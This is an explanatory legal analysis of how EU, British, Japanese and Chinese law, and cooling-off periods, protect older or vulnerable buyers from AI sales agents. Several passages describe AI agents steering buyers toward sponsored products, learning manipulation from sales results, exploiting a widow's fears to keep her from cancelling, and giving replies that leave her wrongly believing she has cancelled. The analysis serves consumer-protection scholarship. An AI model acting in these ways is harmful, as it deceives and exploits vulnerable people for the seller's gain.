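The European Union, Britain and Japan all have laws against exploiting weaknesses that can come with age to make a sale, even if the seller says nothing false. They differ most in how much the seller has to know. In the EU and Britain, the law can apply if the seller should have expected vulnerable people among its customers. Japan's law applies only if the seller knows about the individual buyer's condition. The EU also bans some manipulation by AI, but only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

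Ruth Lowe, the fictional widow, bought an annuity from an insurer's voice agent. Her purchase is a good test of these laws because the agent did not lie to her or rush her.

### The average consumer and the vulnerable consumer

The EU's main law on selling is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which member states have written into their national laws. Under its general rule, a practice is unfair if it falls below the standard of care that consumers can reasonably expect from the trader and is likely to materially distort their decisions. The Directive also bans misleading and aggressive practices and blacklists conduct that is always unfair, such as falsely stating that an offer is about to end.

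Under EU law, courts normally consider how a practice affects an average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". *Digital Regulation*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, notes that people often don't behave this way online, particularly vulnerable people. The EU's Court of Justice loosened the standard slightly in *Compass Banca* (2024), a case about a lender that offered customers unrelated insurance along with personal loans. The court accepted that cognitive biases can impair a consumer's decisions, but held that offering the two products together is not always aggressive or unfair.

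Under Article 5(3) of the Directive, a court considers a practice's effect on the average member of a vulnerable group instead of the average consumer. This applies when the practice is likely to distort the decisions only of a clearly identifiable group whose members are particularly vulnerable to the practice or product because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this.

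Unlike the FTC's test for targeted groups, this one can apply even if the seller did not target older people. An insurer that sells annuities, for example, should expect them to call. The test also doesn't require the seller to recognise each vulnerable customer, which matters for people with undiagnosed decline. A company that answers thousands of calls from people over 75 can foresee that some will have trouble following the conversation, even if it can't tell which ones.

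The test still has two limits. First, the average person over 75 has no serious cognitive problem, so "older people" is too broad a group to help someone with mild impairment. That person's lawyer would have to persuade the court to treat people with cognitive decline as a separate group. Second, the word "only" leaves practices that work on nearly everyone to the ordinary test. The assistants in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment may be an example, since they steered a sample made up mostly of younger adults.

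### When pressure becomes aggressive

Under Article 8 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence in a way that significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to change her decision. The Directive's own definition of undue influence is exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. She does not have to show that she trusted the seller.

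Article 9 lists what a court should consider, including the timing and persistence of the practice, threatening language, and obstacles to cancelling or switching. Another factor is whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A recent bereavement, like the one Ruth mentioned on the first call, fits that description well.

The insurer must have both known about the death and used it to influence her. On the original facts, the agent described the annuity accurately and let her take her time, so the sale was probably not aggressive. It probably would have been aggressive if the agent had said that her husband would have wanted her to settle the matter that night.

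It would be harder to judge whether a midnight deadline is aggressive. In *Orange Polska* (2019), the Court of Justice considered a phone company whose customers had to sign their contracts while a courier waited. The court ruled that this was not aggressive in itself, but could become so if, for example, the courier warned that customers who delayed would get worse terms.

Since 2022, EU countries have had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such as compensation and, where appropriate, termination of the contract. An American buyer has no such right under the FTC Act, which only the FTC can enforce.

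### The AI Act's two bans

The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits a short list of AI uses, and two of the prohibitions could apply to selling. Both have been in force since 2 February 2025 and cover those who deploy AI systems as well as the companies that build them.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a): manipulation | Article 5(1)(b): exploiting vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a weakness due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
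| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides differently | Materially distorts it |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

A regulator has to prove every element in the column, but it doesn't have to prove intent to distort behaviour, because the effect is enough.

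The European Commission explained these elements in guidelines of February 2025. The guidelines distinguish manipulative techniques from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy. Recommendations based on a customer's own preferences can be lawful persuasion. An assistant instructed to push a sponsored book so subtly that nobody notices is much closer to manipulation. The guidelines also recognise that a system may learn during training to manipulate people, even if nobody planned it. That could matter to a company that trains a model on its own sales results.

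The second ban applies even if the technique is neither hidden nor deceptive. One of the Commission's examples is a system that exploits older people's reduced cognitive capacity by targeting them with deceptive personalised offers. Under the guidelines, loneliness alone is not a "specific social or economic situation" because anyone can experience it, though exploiting it might still fall under the first ban. A lonely 50-year-old therefore has less protection than an 80-year-old made vulnerable by age.

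The distortion also has to go beyond the ordinary effect of an advertisement. Evidence about a single customer will rarely show this, because she might have bought the product anyway. A controlled comparison like the e-book experiment could show it. A deployer that tests different scripts may have such evidence about its own agent.

Most ordinary selling falls outside the bans because it doesn't cause significant harm. Financial harm counts, and under the guidelines its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, whether the person can reverse it, and how vulnerable she is. A poor annuity that locks up most of a widow's savings for ten years might meet that threshold. A mediocre health plan that she can leave next year probably wouldn't, unless it left her with a large bill. According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies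 with the law, are not manipulative in themselves.

The bans are therefore likely to apply only to the worst cases, but companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### When the customer must learn that she is talking to AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that talk directly with people so that users learn they are dealing with AI no later than the first interaction. This does not apply where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The preamble says that if a system is intended to deal with people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, the provider should take them into account.

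This disclosure duty is broader than the four American state laws on bots in commerce because it doesn't depend on the customer asking or on proof of an intention to mislead. It falls on the provider that developed the system or had it developed under its own name, which may be a software supplier rather than the insurer using the system to call customers. An insurer that hid from its customers that they were dealing with an AI could still be misleading them under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

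### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the Directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would keep the existing rules on misleading and aggressive practices and add new ones for digital markets. It would apply directly in all 27 member states, replacing their separate national versions of the rules. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal. The rules would apply 12 months after the final text entered into force.

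The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) compares the new vulnerability test with the old one. Under the new test, the reasons for vulnerability would be "disability, age, credulity, or any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The wording on misfortune or circumstance comes from the rules on aggressive practices. If the rest of the test stays the same, Ruth's bereavement could make her a vulnerable consumer under the general rule, and the insurer would only have had to foresee that some callers would be recently widowed.

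In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from categories such as age. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, is more critical. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), she argues that financial pressure, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to a seller, and that companies can detect these states and adapt to them. A court might well decide that ordinary tiredness or loneliness is not serious enough to meet the new test.

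Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU already has a similar rule for online platforms, but Article 10 would cover every trader with an online interface. It fits one-sided advice from a shopping assistant better than most existing rules do, because an interface can manipulate people without stating anything false. It is less certain to apply to a voice on an ordinary phone line, although the general rules on unfair selling would still cover the call.

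The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban some manipulative designs, known as dark patterns, in all circumstances. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the blacklist has 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns, including creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions another, repeatedly trying to make people reverse their decisions, which is particularly relevant to software because it can easily keep repeating a request.

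Domínguez de Olazábal explains that Article 17 of the Act would also cover designs that keep people using a product, such as autoplay and some AI interactions, and would mostly require companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly out of concern for business models. An off switch may do little for a lonely person who enjoys talking to a companion device and does not want to turn it off.

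### Personalised advertising and prices

The limits on personalised advertising would do little for older people. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses data that EU privacy law treats as sensitive, such as health data. A company therefore could not use a dementia diagnosis to choose who sees an advertisement. But age is not sensitive data under that law, so Article 12 would not stop an insurer from targeting annuity advertisements at women over 75 who had recently begun to live alone.

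The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that this ban does not appear in Article 12. *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* (Kitson, 2026) may give readers the wrong impression. It reports that the proposal would restrict personalised advertising and pricing that target minors "or exploit consumer vulnerabilities", which describes the pricing rule better than the advertising rule.

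Article 13 does cover vulnerable adults. It would bar a trader from using profiling to set a personal price in a way reasonably likely to cause harm if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Neither article would oblige traders to collect more personal data to find out. This protects privacy, but it also means that Article 13 would do little to restrict a seller that learns little about its customers.

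### Agents that buy for the customer

Article 26 would regulate software that can make contracts on a consumer's behalf. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at William Fry, explains that the article covers both a retailer's own shopping assistant and independent agents that buy from many shops. On first use, the customer would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only purchases that meet criteria she sets, or none, and she could change that choice at any time. A daughter could help her mother set a maximum price while her mother is thinking clearly, and the limit would remain in place if her judgment later faltered.

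The strictest rule applies when the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant. The agent would have to disclose this and get the customer's confirmation, even if she had chosen to let it buy without asking. The proposal gives sponsored suggestions as one example. An assistant that picks a brand of coffee because the brand paid for the placement would have to tell the customer and get her approval before buying it.

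Legal 500 describes this as a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". It is narrower than the duty that Owens and Law want for AI agents in America, since an agent with a conflict of interest could still promote the sponsored product if it asked before buying. Like the labels in the e-book experiment, the disclosure may change few decisions, because the assistant may already have convinced the customer by the time she has to confirm a purchase.

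Article 26 does not cover most of the agents that older customers meet on the phone, because those agents do not make contracts on the customer's behalf. A screening agent transfers the caller to a broker, and an insurer's agent speaks for the insurer. Financial services, which include insurance under EU consumer law, are also exempt. Article 26 therefore does not apply to some of the purchases where a customer has most to lose, although other financial rules and the general law on unfair selling still do.

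### Fines and the argument over the proposal

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, enforcement is the main reason for replacing the Directive. The Commission wants to investigate some large cross-border cases itself, but it can only enforce rules that apply directly. It could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum fine under national law would be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

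*Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European federation of consumer organisations, BEUC, had called for a new definition of the average consumer that reflects everyone's potential vulnerability online. This would help people outside the recognised vulnerable groups, without requiring anyone to prove a diagnosis. BEUC also wanted companies to design for fairness from the start. In *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, a critical analysis on the German news site netzpolitik.org, Meineck (2026) argues that the proposed Digital Fairness Act is too lenient on addictive design and personalised advertising.

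Business-backed groups are wary of rules based on vulnerability. CCIA, a technology trade association, agrees in *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) that vulnerable consumers need special attention but calls for balance. CIPL (2026), a data-policy think tank with corporate members, argued before the proposal came out that protecting people by categories such as age or health could clash with EU privacy and platform laws, which restrict the use of sensitive data. The conflict is real for health, because a company would need medical information to treat customers with dementia differently. It is weaker for age. A ban on manipulating any consumer would avoid the conflict because companies wouldn't need to identify who is vulnerable.

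Several academics broadly support the proposal. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück University, calls it the biggest reform of consumer law in 20 years and considers the rules on shopping agents especially important (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, *Digitalregeln*, 2026). He has a stake in those rules, since the Commission's impact assessment cites his work on AI agents. Sibony and colleagues think the Act's title is misleading because the Act would also govern offline selling. They want the Commission to be able to update the whole blacklist, not just the digital part. That could matter for older customers, who still buy many things by phone or at the door.

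### Britain

Britain kept its own version of the Directive after leaving the EU, then replaced it in April 2025 with part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act keeps the bans on misleading and aggressive practices and recognises that people may be vulnerable because of their age, health, credulity or "the circumstances they are in". Unlike the EU proposal, it does not require these circumstances to be grave.

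The Act also lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decide for itself whether a company has broken consumer law. Previously, it had to go to court. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) states that a business is as responsible for an AI agent's conduct as for an employee's, even when another company designed or supplied the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may have to compensate customers.

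The guidance tells businesses to disclose that an agent is AI if knowing this might affect people's decisions. It also tells them to test the agent before release, have someone with suitable experience review its conversations regularly, and fix problems especially quickly if the agent deals with vulnerable customers or large numbers of people.

In one of the CMA's examples, which is close to insurance broking, an AI agent asks customers what they want and finds the cheapest matching deals. The CMA expects the business to disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks results and whether it has links with suppliers. The guidance is mainly about accuracy and openness, and does not discuss pressure or emotional tactics. It recommends A/B testing, which compares two versions of an agent, to check performance, but does not warn about using such tests to find the most persuasive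 script.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also regulates insurers and investment firms, and its rules are more demanding. Its 2021 guidance defines a vulnerable customer as someone who, because of personal circumstances, is especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm doesn't take enough care. The causes it lists include poor health, low financial resilience, limited skills and life events such as bereavement. In the FCA's 2024 survey, 49% of British adults had at least one such characteristic.

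Since July 2023, the UK Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must avoid causing foreseeable harm, offer fair value, and check that customers can understand what they are told. They must also monitor whether some groups, such as vulnerable customers, get worse results than others. A British firm with an overall rise in enrolments, like the one eHealth published, would still need to know how its vulnerable customers had fared.

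Ruth would have a fairly strong case under these rules. The insurer knew she was newly widowed and sold her an annuity that paid noticeably less than rival products and tied up most of her money. Even though its agent was truthful, the insurer would have to show that it had taken care to avoid harming her and that the annuity was fair value. She couldn't sue for a breach of the Duty itself, but she could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and can order a firm to pay compensation.

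### Japan's right to rescind

Japan gives some older buyers a direct right to undo a contract. An amendment to its Consumer Contract Act, in force since June 2019, applies to people whose judgement has declined significantly because of ageing or a mental or physical disorder. The buyer can rescind the contract if all of the following are true:

- She was excessively anxious about keeping up her present way of life, for example because of her health or income.
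- The seller knew about her condition and her anxiety.
- The seller stirred up that anxiety by telling her, without a reasonable basis, that she would struggle to keep up her present life unless she signed.
- This distressed her, and she agreed to the contract as a result.

Suppose an agent tells a man with dementia, who is already frightened about money, that he will lose his home unless he buys an annuity tonight. He could rescind the contract if the agent had no good reason to say this and the seller counts as knowing about his condition. Ruth could not, because her judgement had not declined significantly and the agent never frightened her. Someone with mild impairment might also be unable to, because "significantly" sets a high bar. The knowledge requirement raises the same difficulty as in the Australian cases on unconscionable dealing.

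An older provision of the Act may be more useful against an AI sales agent. Since 2017, a buyer has been able to rescind a contract for far more of a product than she would normally need, if the seller knew the quantity was excessive when it encouraged her to buy. She doesn't have to prove any decline or distress. The seller's knowledge is easier to prove when its shopping assistant stores past orders. If the assistant urges a customer to buy a fifth bottle of the same vitamins this month, the seller already has a record of the other four.

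### China's rules for human-like AI

China has regulated AI companions more directly. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft would have banned providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it did not limit this ban to cases of significant harm.

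The draft also required providers to help older users name an emergency contact, and to notify that person if the user's life, health or property was in danger. It barred providers from imitating an older user's relatives, which would rule out a companion that speaks to a widow in her late husband's voice. Companies that offer such services should check how these protections are worded in the final measures, which took effect in July 2026.

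An ordinary insurance screening agent is unlikely to count as an emotional companion, but a companion device that carries paid offers could. The draft's reference to property is the part most relevant to selling, because it resembles the American rules on trusted contacts. Both are weak when the provider's own offers threaten the user's savings.

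## Do cooling-off periods undo a bad sale?

Cooling-off periods seem to undo few sales, because few buyers use them. A cooling-off period is a time after a sale in which the buyer may cancel without giving a reason. In principle it is the simplest remedy an older customer has, because she doesn't have to prove that the seller pressured her or knew about a weakness. Contract law would probably leave Ruth Lowe's annuity in place, but if she lives in California, she can return it within 30 days and get her $150,000 back.

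### Which sales a buyer can cancel

The main American cooling-off rule does not cover most sales by AI agents because it generally excludes sales made entirely by phone or online. It also excludes insurance and securities, wherever they are sold. In "door-to-door" sales worth more than $25, the Federal Trade Commission requires sellers to tell buyers that they can cancel within three business days. The agency's 2015 amendment, *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes*, separated sales in the buyer's home from those in other places, such as a rented hotel room. The threshold for those other places is now $130, according to UpCounsel, a legal services company.

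Lexaris' *16 CFR Part 429* reproduces the definition of a door-to-door sale. The seller or a representative must "personally" solicit the sale, and the buyer must agree to it somewhere other than the seller's place of business. A sale can qualify even if the buyer invited the seller. A widower who buys new windows during a phone call from an AI agent therefore has no federal right to cancel. If the agent instead books a visit from a human who sells him the same windows at his kitchen table, he has three days to cancel. A companion device that sells him something at that table probably falls outside the rule, since the sale happens online and nobody has visited him.

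State laws and insurance rules fill some of the gaps:

| Rule | Time to cancel | Does it cover a sale by an AI agent? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Cooling-Off Rule | 3 business days | Not if the whole sale is by phone or online |
| California's home solicitation law | 5 business days from age 65, 3 for younger buyers | Uncertain by phone, because the law concerns sales away from the seller's usual premises |
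| California's rule on life insurance and annuities | 30 days from age 60 | Yes |
| Medigap, private insurance that fills gaps in Medicare | 30 days | Yes |
| EU rule on distance sales | 14 days for most purchases | Yes |
| EU rule on unsolicited home visits | 14 days, or 30 where a country chooses | No |

Insurance cooling-off periods, known as free looks, are the most useful here because they depend on the product, not on how the company sold it. Cooling-off rules for other products can cover phone sales too. Japan gives buyers eight days to cancel after many unsolicited sales calls, the same as after a salesperson visits their home.

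Medicare Advantage plans have no free look, but their enrolment rules may work better. Someone who enrols in November can cancel before her cover starts on 1 January, and she can then change plans once by 31 March. By then she may have found a problem with the plan, such as a bill from a cardiologist outside its network. Leaving the plan doesn't always restore her earlier cover, though. If she dropped a Medigap policy to join, insurers in most states can refuse to sell her a new one because of her health, with a few exceptions.

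### Europe's withdrawal button

EU law already gave buyers 14 days to withdraw from most distance sales. Euro Weekly News' *The EU is about to make cancelling online purchases much easier* (2026) identifies the problem as finding a simple way to use that right. Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which has applied since 19 June 2026, requires businesses that sell through a website or app to provide a withdrawal function there. The directive is mainly about financial services, but this duty covers all online traders, according to *Distance Marketing of Financial Services Directive (EU) 2023/2673* by the MCCAA, Malta's consumer regulator.

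The withdrawal function has to be prominent, clearly labelled and available for the whole withdrawal period. According to ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*, the buyer identifies the contract and confirms that she wants to withdraw, and the trader promptly sends her a record of what she submitted and when. That record could be important to someone who later can't remember whether she cancelled. Buyers can still withdraw by form or email if they prefer.

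This duty covers a shopping assistant in a retailer's app, but probably not a voice agent on an ordinary phone line, because the directive refers to contracts made through an online interface. A buyer on the phone would still have 14 days to withdraw, but the seller wouldn't have to provide a withdrawal button.

The directive also lets customers ask for a human when a company uses online tools such as chatbots to sell them financial services at a distance. They can ask before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards. Where a more specific EU law already governs how sellers explain a product, as with insurance, that law may apply instead. Customers also have to make the request themselves, and those who are content with the agent have no reason to. *Position Paper DFA* (2025), from the Portuguese consumer group DECO, goes further and calls for a right to human review of contracts that consumers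 make with AI.

The European Commission's proposals of November 2026 would mostly help people leave subscriptions. They include easier cancellation, limits on unwanted automatic renewals and a right to human customer support. The law firm Freshfields had already pointed out that the button covers only the 14-day right, not later cancellations. ECC-Net, the network of centres that advise European shoppers, wanted a way to end any online subscription in two or three clicks, like the cancel buttons that Germany and France already require. An earlier list of options, described by the law firm A&L Goodbody, had included a right to complain to a human instead of a chatbot.

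A directive accompanying the Digital Fairness Act would amend the law that contains the 14-day right of withdrawal. The European Commission says the amendments would cut traders' paperwork without weakening protection, and its list of what the Act covers does not include a longer withdrawal period for older buyers. Osborne Clarke reported earlier that the Commission was considering "rebalancing" the right for streaming subscriptions, which would matter little to someone buying insurance. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the package would also remove a separate rule against manipulative design in distance sales of financial services, because the Act's general ban would absorb it. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough from AI agents.

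### Why a few days might help

The usual argument for a cooling-off period is that strong feelings pass. A buyer who signed because an agent alarmed her about nursing-home costs may see the purchase differently a few days later. The period can also help buyers who were calm when they signed, because it gives them time to show the papers to a relative or look up a competing product.

Experimental support for the first idea is mixed. In *Cooling Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2015) had people respond to unfair offers in a bargaining game and then let them reconsider after 24 hours. Fewer people rejected the offers after the delay when the stakes were tickets for large prizes, but the delay made no clear difference when the stakes were small sums of cash. Anger at an unfair offer is also a poor proxy for a widow's grief. Ruth's husband died six weeks ago and she will still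 be grieving in thirty days, so the chance to talk to her daughter will probably help her more than the passage of time.

A cooling-off period may even make the sale easier. An agent can truthfully tell a hesitant customer that she has 30 days to change her mind and so has nothing to lose by signing tonight. If she then does nothing, she remains bound by a contract she signed partly because of a law meant to protect her.

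### Why buyers let the time run out

People value things more once they own them. In experiments by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), people who had just received a mug typically asked about twice as much to sell it as others would pay for one. A buyer may be just as reluctant to give up a policy that she would no longer choose to buy. This effect isn't obviously stronger in old age. Kovalchik and colleagues (2005) gave several tasks of this kind to students and to healthy people with an average age of 82. The older group made similar decisions to the students and was in some respects less biased.

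Buyers also like to be consistent with what they have already said and done. In *Influence*, the psychologist Robert Cialdini reports that when states introduced cooling-off laws, door-to-door companies had customers rather than salesmen fill in the sales agreement, and far fewer customers cancelled. An AI agent can get much the same effect by asking a customer to say in her own words why the plan suits her. This tactic is hard to prohibit because the question is also a reasonable way to check that she has understood the plan.

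Embarrassment can also keep a buyer from cancelling, because she has to admit that she made a mistake. Like some fraud victims, an older buyer may say nothing for fear of losing her independence.

Cancelling also takes effort. Under the FTC's rule, the buyer has to send written notice before the deadline, as UpCounsel notes, so phoning the company isn't enough. According to eCFR's *§ 429.1 The Rule*, the seller must provide a cancellation form and a completed receipt or contract in the language used for the sales pitch, and must tell the buyer aloud that she can cancel. These duties should make cancelling easier, but three business days is still a short time for someone who needs a lift to the post office.

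Age matters most through its effect on memory, and again the main difference is between healthy ageing and decline. Henry, MacLeod and colleagues (2004) pooled studies of how well people remember to do what they had planned. Older adults did worse than younger ones in the laboratory but better in everyday tasks, perhaps because they keep calendars and lead more regular lives. A healthy 75-year-old may well remember to cancel a purchase in time, but someone with early memory loss may forget the deadline, and perhaps also the doubts that made her want to cancel.

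Lawmakers who worry about older buyers tend to give them more time to cancel, as California does. This helps someone whose daughter visits every second weekend and can look over the purchase, but it could also lead fewer people to cancel. Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling (2016) combined earlier studies of shops' return policies and found that longer deadlines went with fewer returns. People may put off the decision because there is no hurry, and get used to the product in the meantime. Most of that research concerns ordinary retail goods, so it is a reason to test longer periods for insurance before relying on them, but not to shorten existing ones.

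### How many people cancel?

Law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses that had to offer cooling-off periods. His paper, *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), reports that customers rarely used them, and its subtitle calls forty years of written notices an experiment in "illusory consumer protection". The survey also found some signs that telling buyers about their right to cancel aloud, as well as in writing, led more of them to use it. If so, an AI agent could reliably tell buyers on every call, and a recording would show whether it had.

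A low cancellation rate is hard to interpret, though. Most buyers may be happy with what they bought. Sellers may also behave better when they know a customer can back out, and a count of cancellations would miss the bad sales this prevents. In addition, Sovern relied on what businesses reported about themselves. To judge how well a cooling-off period works, researchers would need to know how many buyers regretted the purchase within the period and what share of them cancelled.

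There appear to be no public figures that break down cancellations by age or compare sales by AI agents with sales by people. Insurers must know how often their customers aged 65, 75 and 85 cancel during the free-look period. A regulator could ask for those numbers, and a company with AI sales agents could publish them more easily than almost any other measure of whether it sells fairly.

The best recent evidence about inaction comes from subscriptions. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney used payment-card records to study what happens when a bank replaces a customer's card. A subscription on the old card may then lapse unless the customer enters the new details, so she has to choose whether to keep paying. Many more people dropped their subscriptions at that point than in other months. Across the ten services studied, Einav and his colleagues estimated that customers'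 inattention raised sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%. A $150,000 annuity is harder to overlook than a small recurring payment, but the study suggests that many people who don't cancel have not actually decided to keep what they bought.

### Waiting before the sale

A delay before the sale avoids most of these problems. The customer hasn't bought anything yet, so she has nothing to return and no mistake to admit. If she forgets about it, no sale takes place.

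From 2023 until this autumn, Medicare agents generally had to wait 48 hours after a person agreed to an appointment about specific plans before holding it, with exceptions for people who walked into an office and for the last four days of an enrolment period. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule* reports that the new rule abolishes this wait, along with a 12-hour gap between educational events and sales events, and that most of its changes took effect on 1 October 2026. CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) lists the limits it removed on when and how people can talk to licensed agents among rules that had "limited beneficiary choice".

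Sellers had complained about the wait. New Horizons (2026), a marketing firm that serves insurance agents, wrote that it often meant "lost momentum", missed follow-ups and frustration on both sides, even when the customer was ready to go ahead. The objection is partly fair. A customer who has already compared the plans himself gains nothing from waiting two days, and he may not get round to calling again. But slowing the sale is much of the point of a cooling-off rule, and a sale that the customer drops after two days of thought may not have been a good one. CMS's fact sheet doesn't give the number of people who changed their minds during the wait, which regulators would need to know before scrapping the rule.

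According to *Marketing rules for Medicare health & drug plans*, an agent still needs a completed appointment form and may discuss only the products the customer agreed to hear about. A sales event may now immediately follow an educational one, but the speaker must announce the change and give people a chance to leave. After the meeting, a plan representative may phone to check that the customer wants to join and understands the plan. That call could catch a mistake, but the plan isn't required to make it.

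Britain has better evidence on making customers wait before they buy. Since 2015, car dealers there have had to wait two clear days before they sell "gap" insurance, which covers the difference between what a motor insurer pays for a written-off car and what the owner paid or still owes. Customers who contact the dealer themselves can buy a day earlier. The Financial Conduct Authority evaluated the rule in 2018 and found that these add-on sales had fallen by roughly a fifth. The short pause evidently changed what many people did. That doesn't prove they were better off without the insurance, but it was widely regarded as poor value. Brokerage firms can also delay payments by placing temporary holds on transactions, but only when somebody already suspects exploitation.

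A cooling-off rule has to cover what the seller may do during the waiting period. An AI agent could call every morning with a friendly reminder, and two days of these calls might be worse for a lonely customer than a single sales call.

### If silence meant no

A stricter rule would let the sale lapse unless the buyer confirmed it later. EU law already lets member states make a phone sale binding on the buyer only after she signs the offer or accepts it in writing. In Britain, a first-time customer of a firm that sells certain high-risk investments has to wait at least 24 hours and then confirm that she wants to proceed.

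This example uses assumed rates to show how the rules differ. Of 1,000 sales, buyers regret 100 within a week. Under the cooling-off rule, 10% of the regretful buyers cancel and none of the satisfied ones do. Under the reconfirmation rule, 90% of the satisfied buyers confirm, and so do 30% of the regretful ones, out of embarrassment or because the agent persuades them.

| Outcome | Sale stands unless the buyer cancels | Sale lapses unless the buyer confirms |
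|---|---|---|
| Regretted sales undone | 10 | 70 |
| Regretted sales that stand | 90 | 30 |
| Wanted sales that stand | 900 | 810 |
| Wanted sales lost | 0 | 90 |

Reconfirmation undoes 60 more regretted sales, but 90 people lose something they wanted because they didn't get round to confirming. On these numbers, it is the better rule if a regretted sale does more than 1.5 times as much harm as the loss of a wanted one (90 divided by 60).

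Ruth's annuity easily meets that condition. A satisfied buyer who forgets to confirm can usually apply again the next week, while a regretful one may lose access to most of her savings for ten years. The condition is harder to meet for a Medicare plan sold on 5 December, because the enrolment window closes two days later and a woman whose enrolment lapsed might go without drug cover for months. Medicare buyers also have less need of the stricter rule, because they can already switch plans until 31 March.

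The result also depends on the assumed rates. If only 60% of satisfied buyers confirm, 360 wanted sales are lost, and a regretted sale would have to do six times as much harm as a lost one to justify reconfirmation. Such a low confirmation rate is most likely among customers with poor memories, whom the rule is supposed to protect. If instead clear spoken notice and a well-timed reminder persuaded 40% of regretful buyers to cancel under the ordinary rule, reconfirmation would undo only 30 more regretted sales, and each would have to do three times as much harm as a lost sale. A company could measure all of these rates by trying both rules on similar groups of customers.

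Neither rule helps a buyer who has no regrets. In the e-book experiment, some people gave up their book only after learning about the steering. A customer who believes the agent compared the plans fairly will confirm a poor choice as readily as a good one and let any cooling-off period expire. Extra time does little for her unless somebody tells her what the agent left out.

### When the agent that sold it handles the cancellation

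Suppose Ruth calls the insurer on the twentieth day to say she is no longer sure about the annuity. The AI agent that sold it to her answers. It has a record that she wanted a steady income, and it asks what has changed.

This could be good for her. She doesn't have to wait in a queue or explain herself to a salesman who is about to lose his commission, and she might find it less embarrassing. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues interviewed people through an animated character on a screen. People who believed a computer controlled the character were less afraid to disclose personal matters than those who believed a person did. An agent with suitable instructions could cancel the annuity within a minute, even at eleven at night, and send her a written record.

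The insurer, however, has an incentive to instruct the agent differently. Companies already work to keep customers from leaving. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard for them to cancel. According to the FTC, Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. An AI agent can replace confusing web pages with a pleasant conversation, and the company can test which conversation keeps the most customers. The agent can also use information from the sale. If Ruth bought the annuity because she was afraid of burdening her daughter, the agent can bring up that fear when she tries to cancel.

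Ruth may also fail to cancel because her statement is too vague. "I'm not sure about it any more" may be a question, a complaint or an attempt to cancel. If the agent treats it as a question and answers it kindly, she may hang up believing that she has cancelled, or that she no longer needs to, and let the thirty days run out. EU law requires an unequivocal statement that the buyer is withdrawing, and she has to prove that she made one. The transcript would help her prove it, if she can get it. Where the law requires written notice, as the FTC's rule does, even a clear phone call may not count, and an agent that replies "I've made a note of that" could leave her wrongly believing that she has cancelled.

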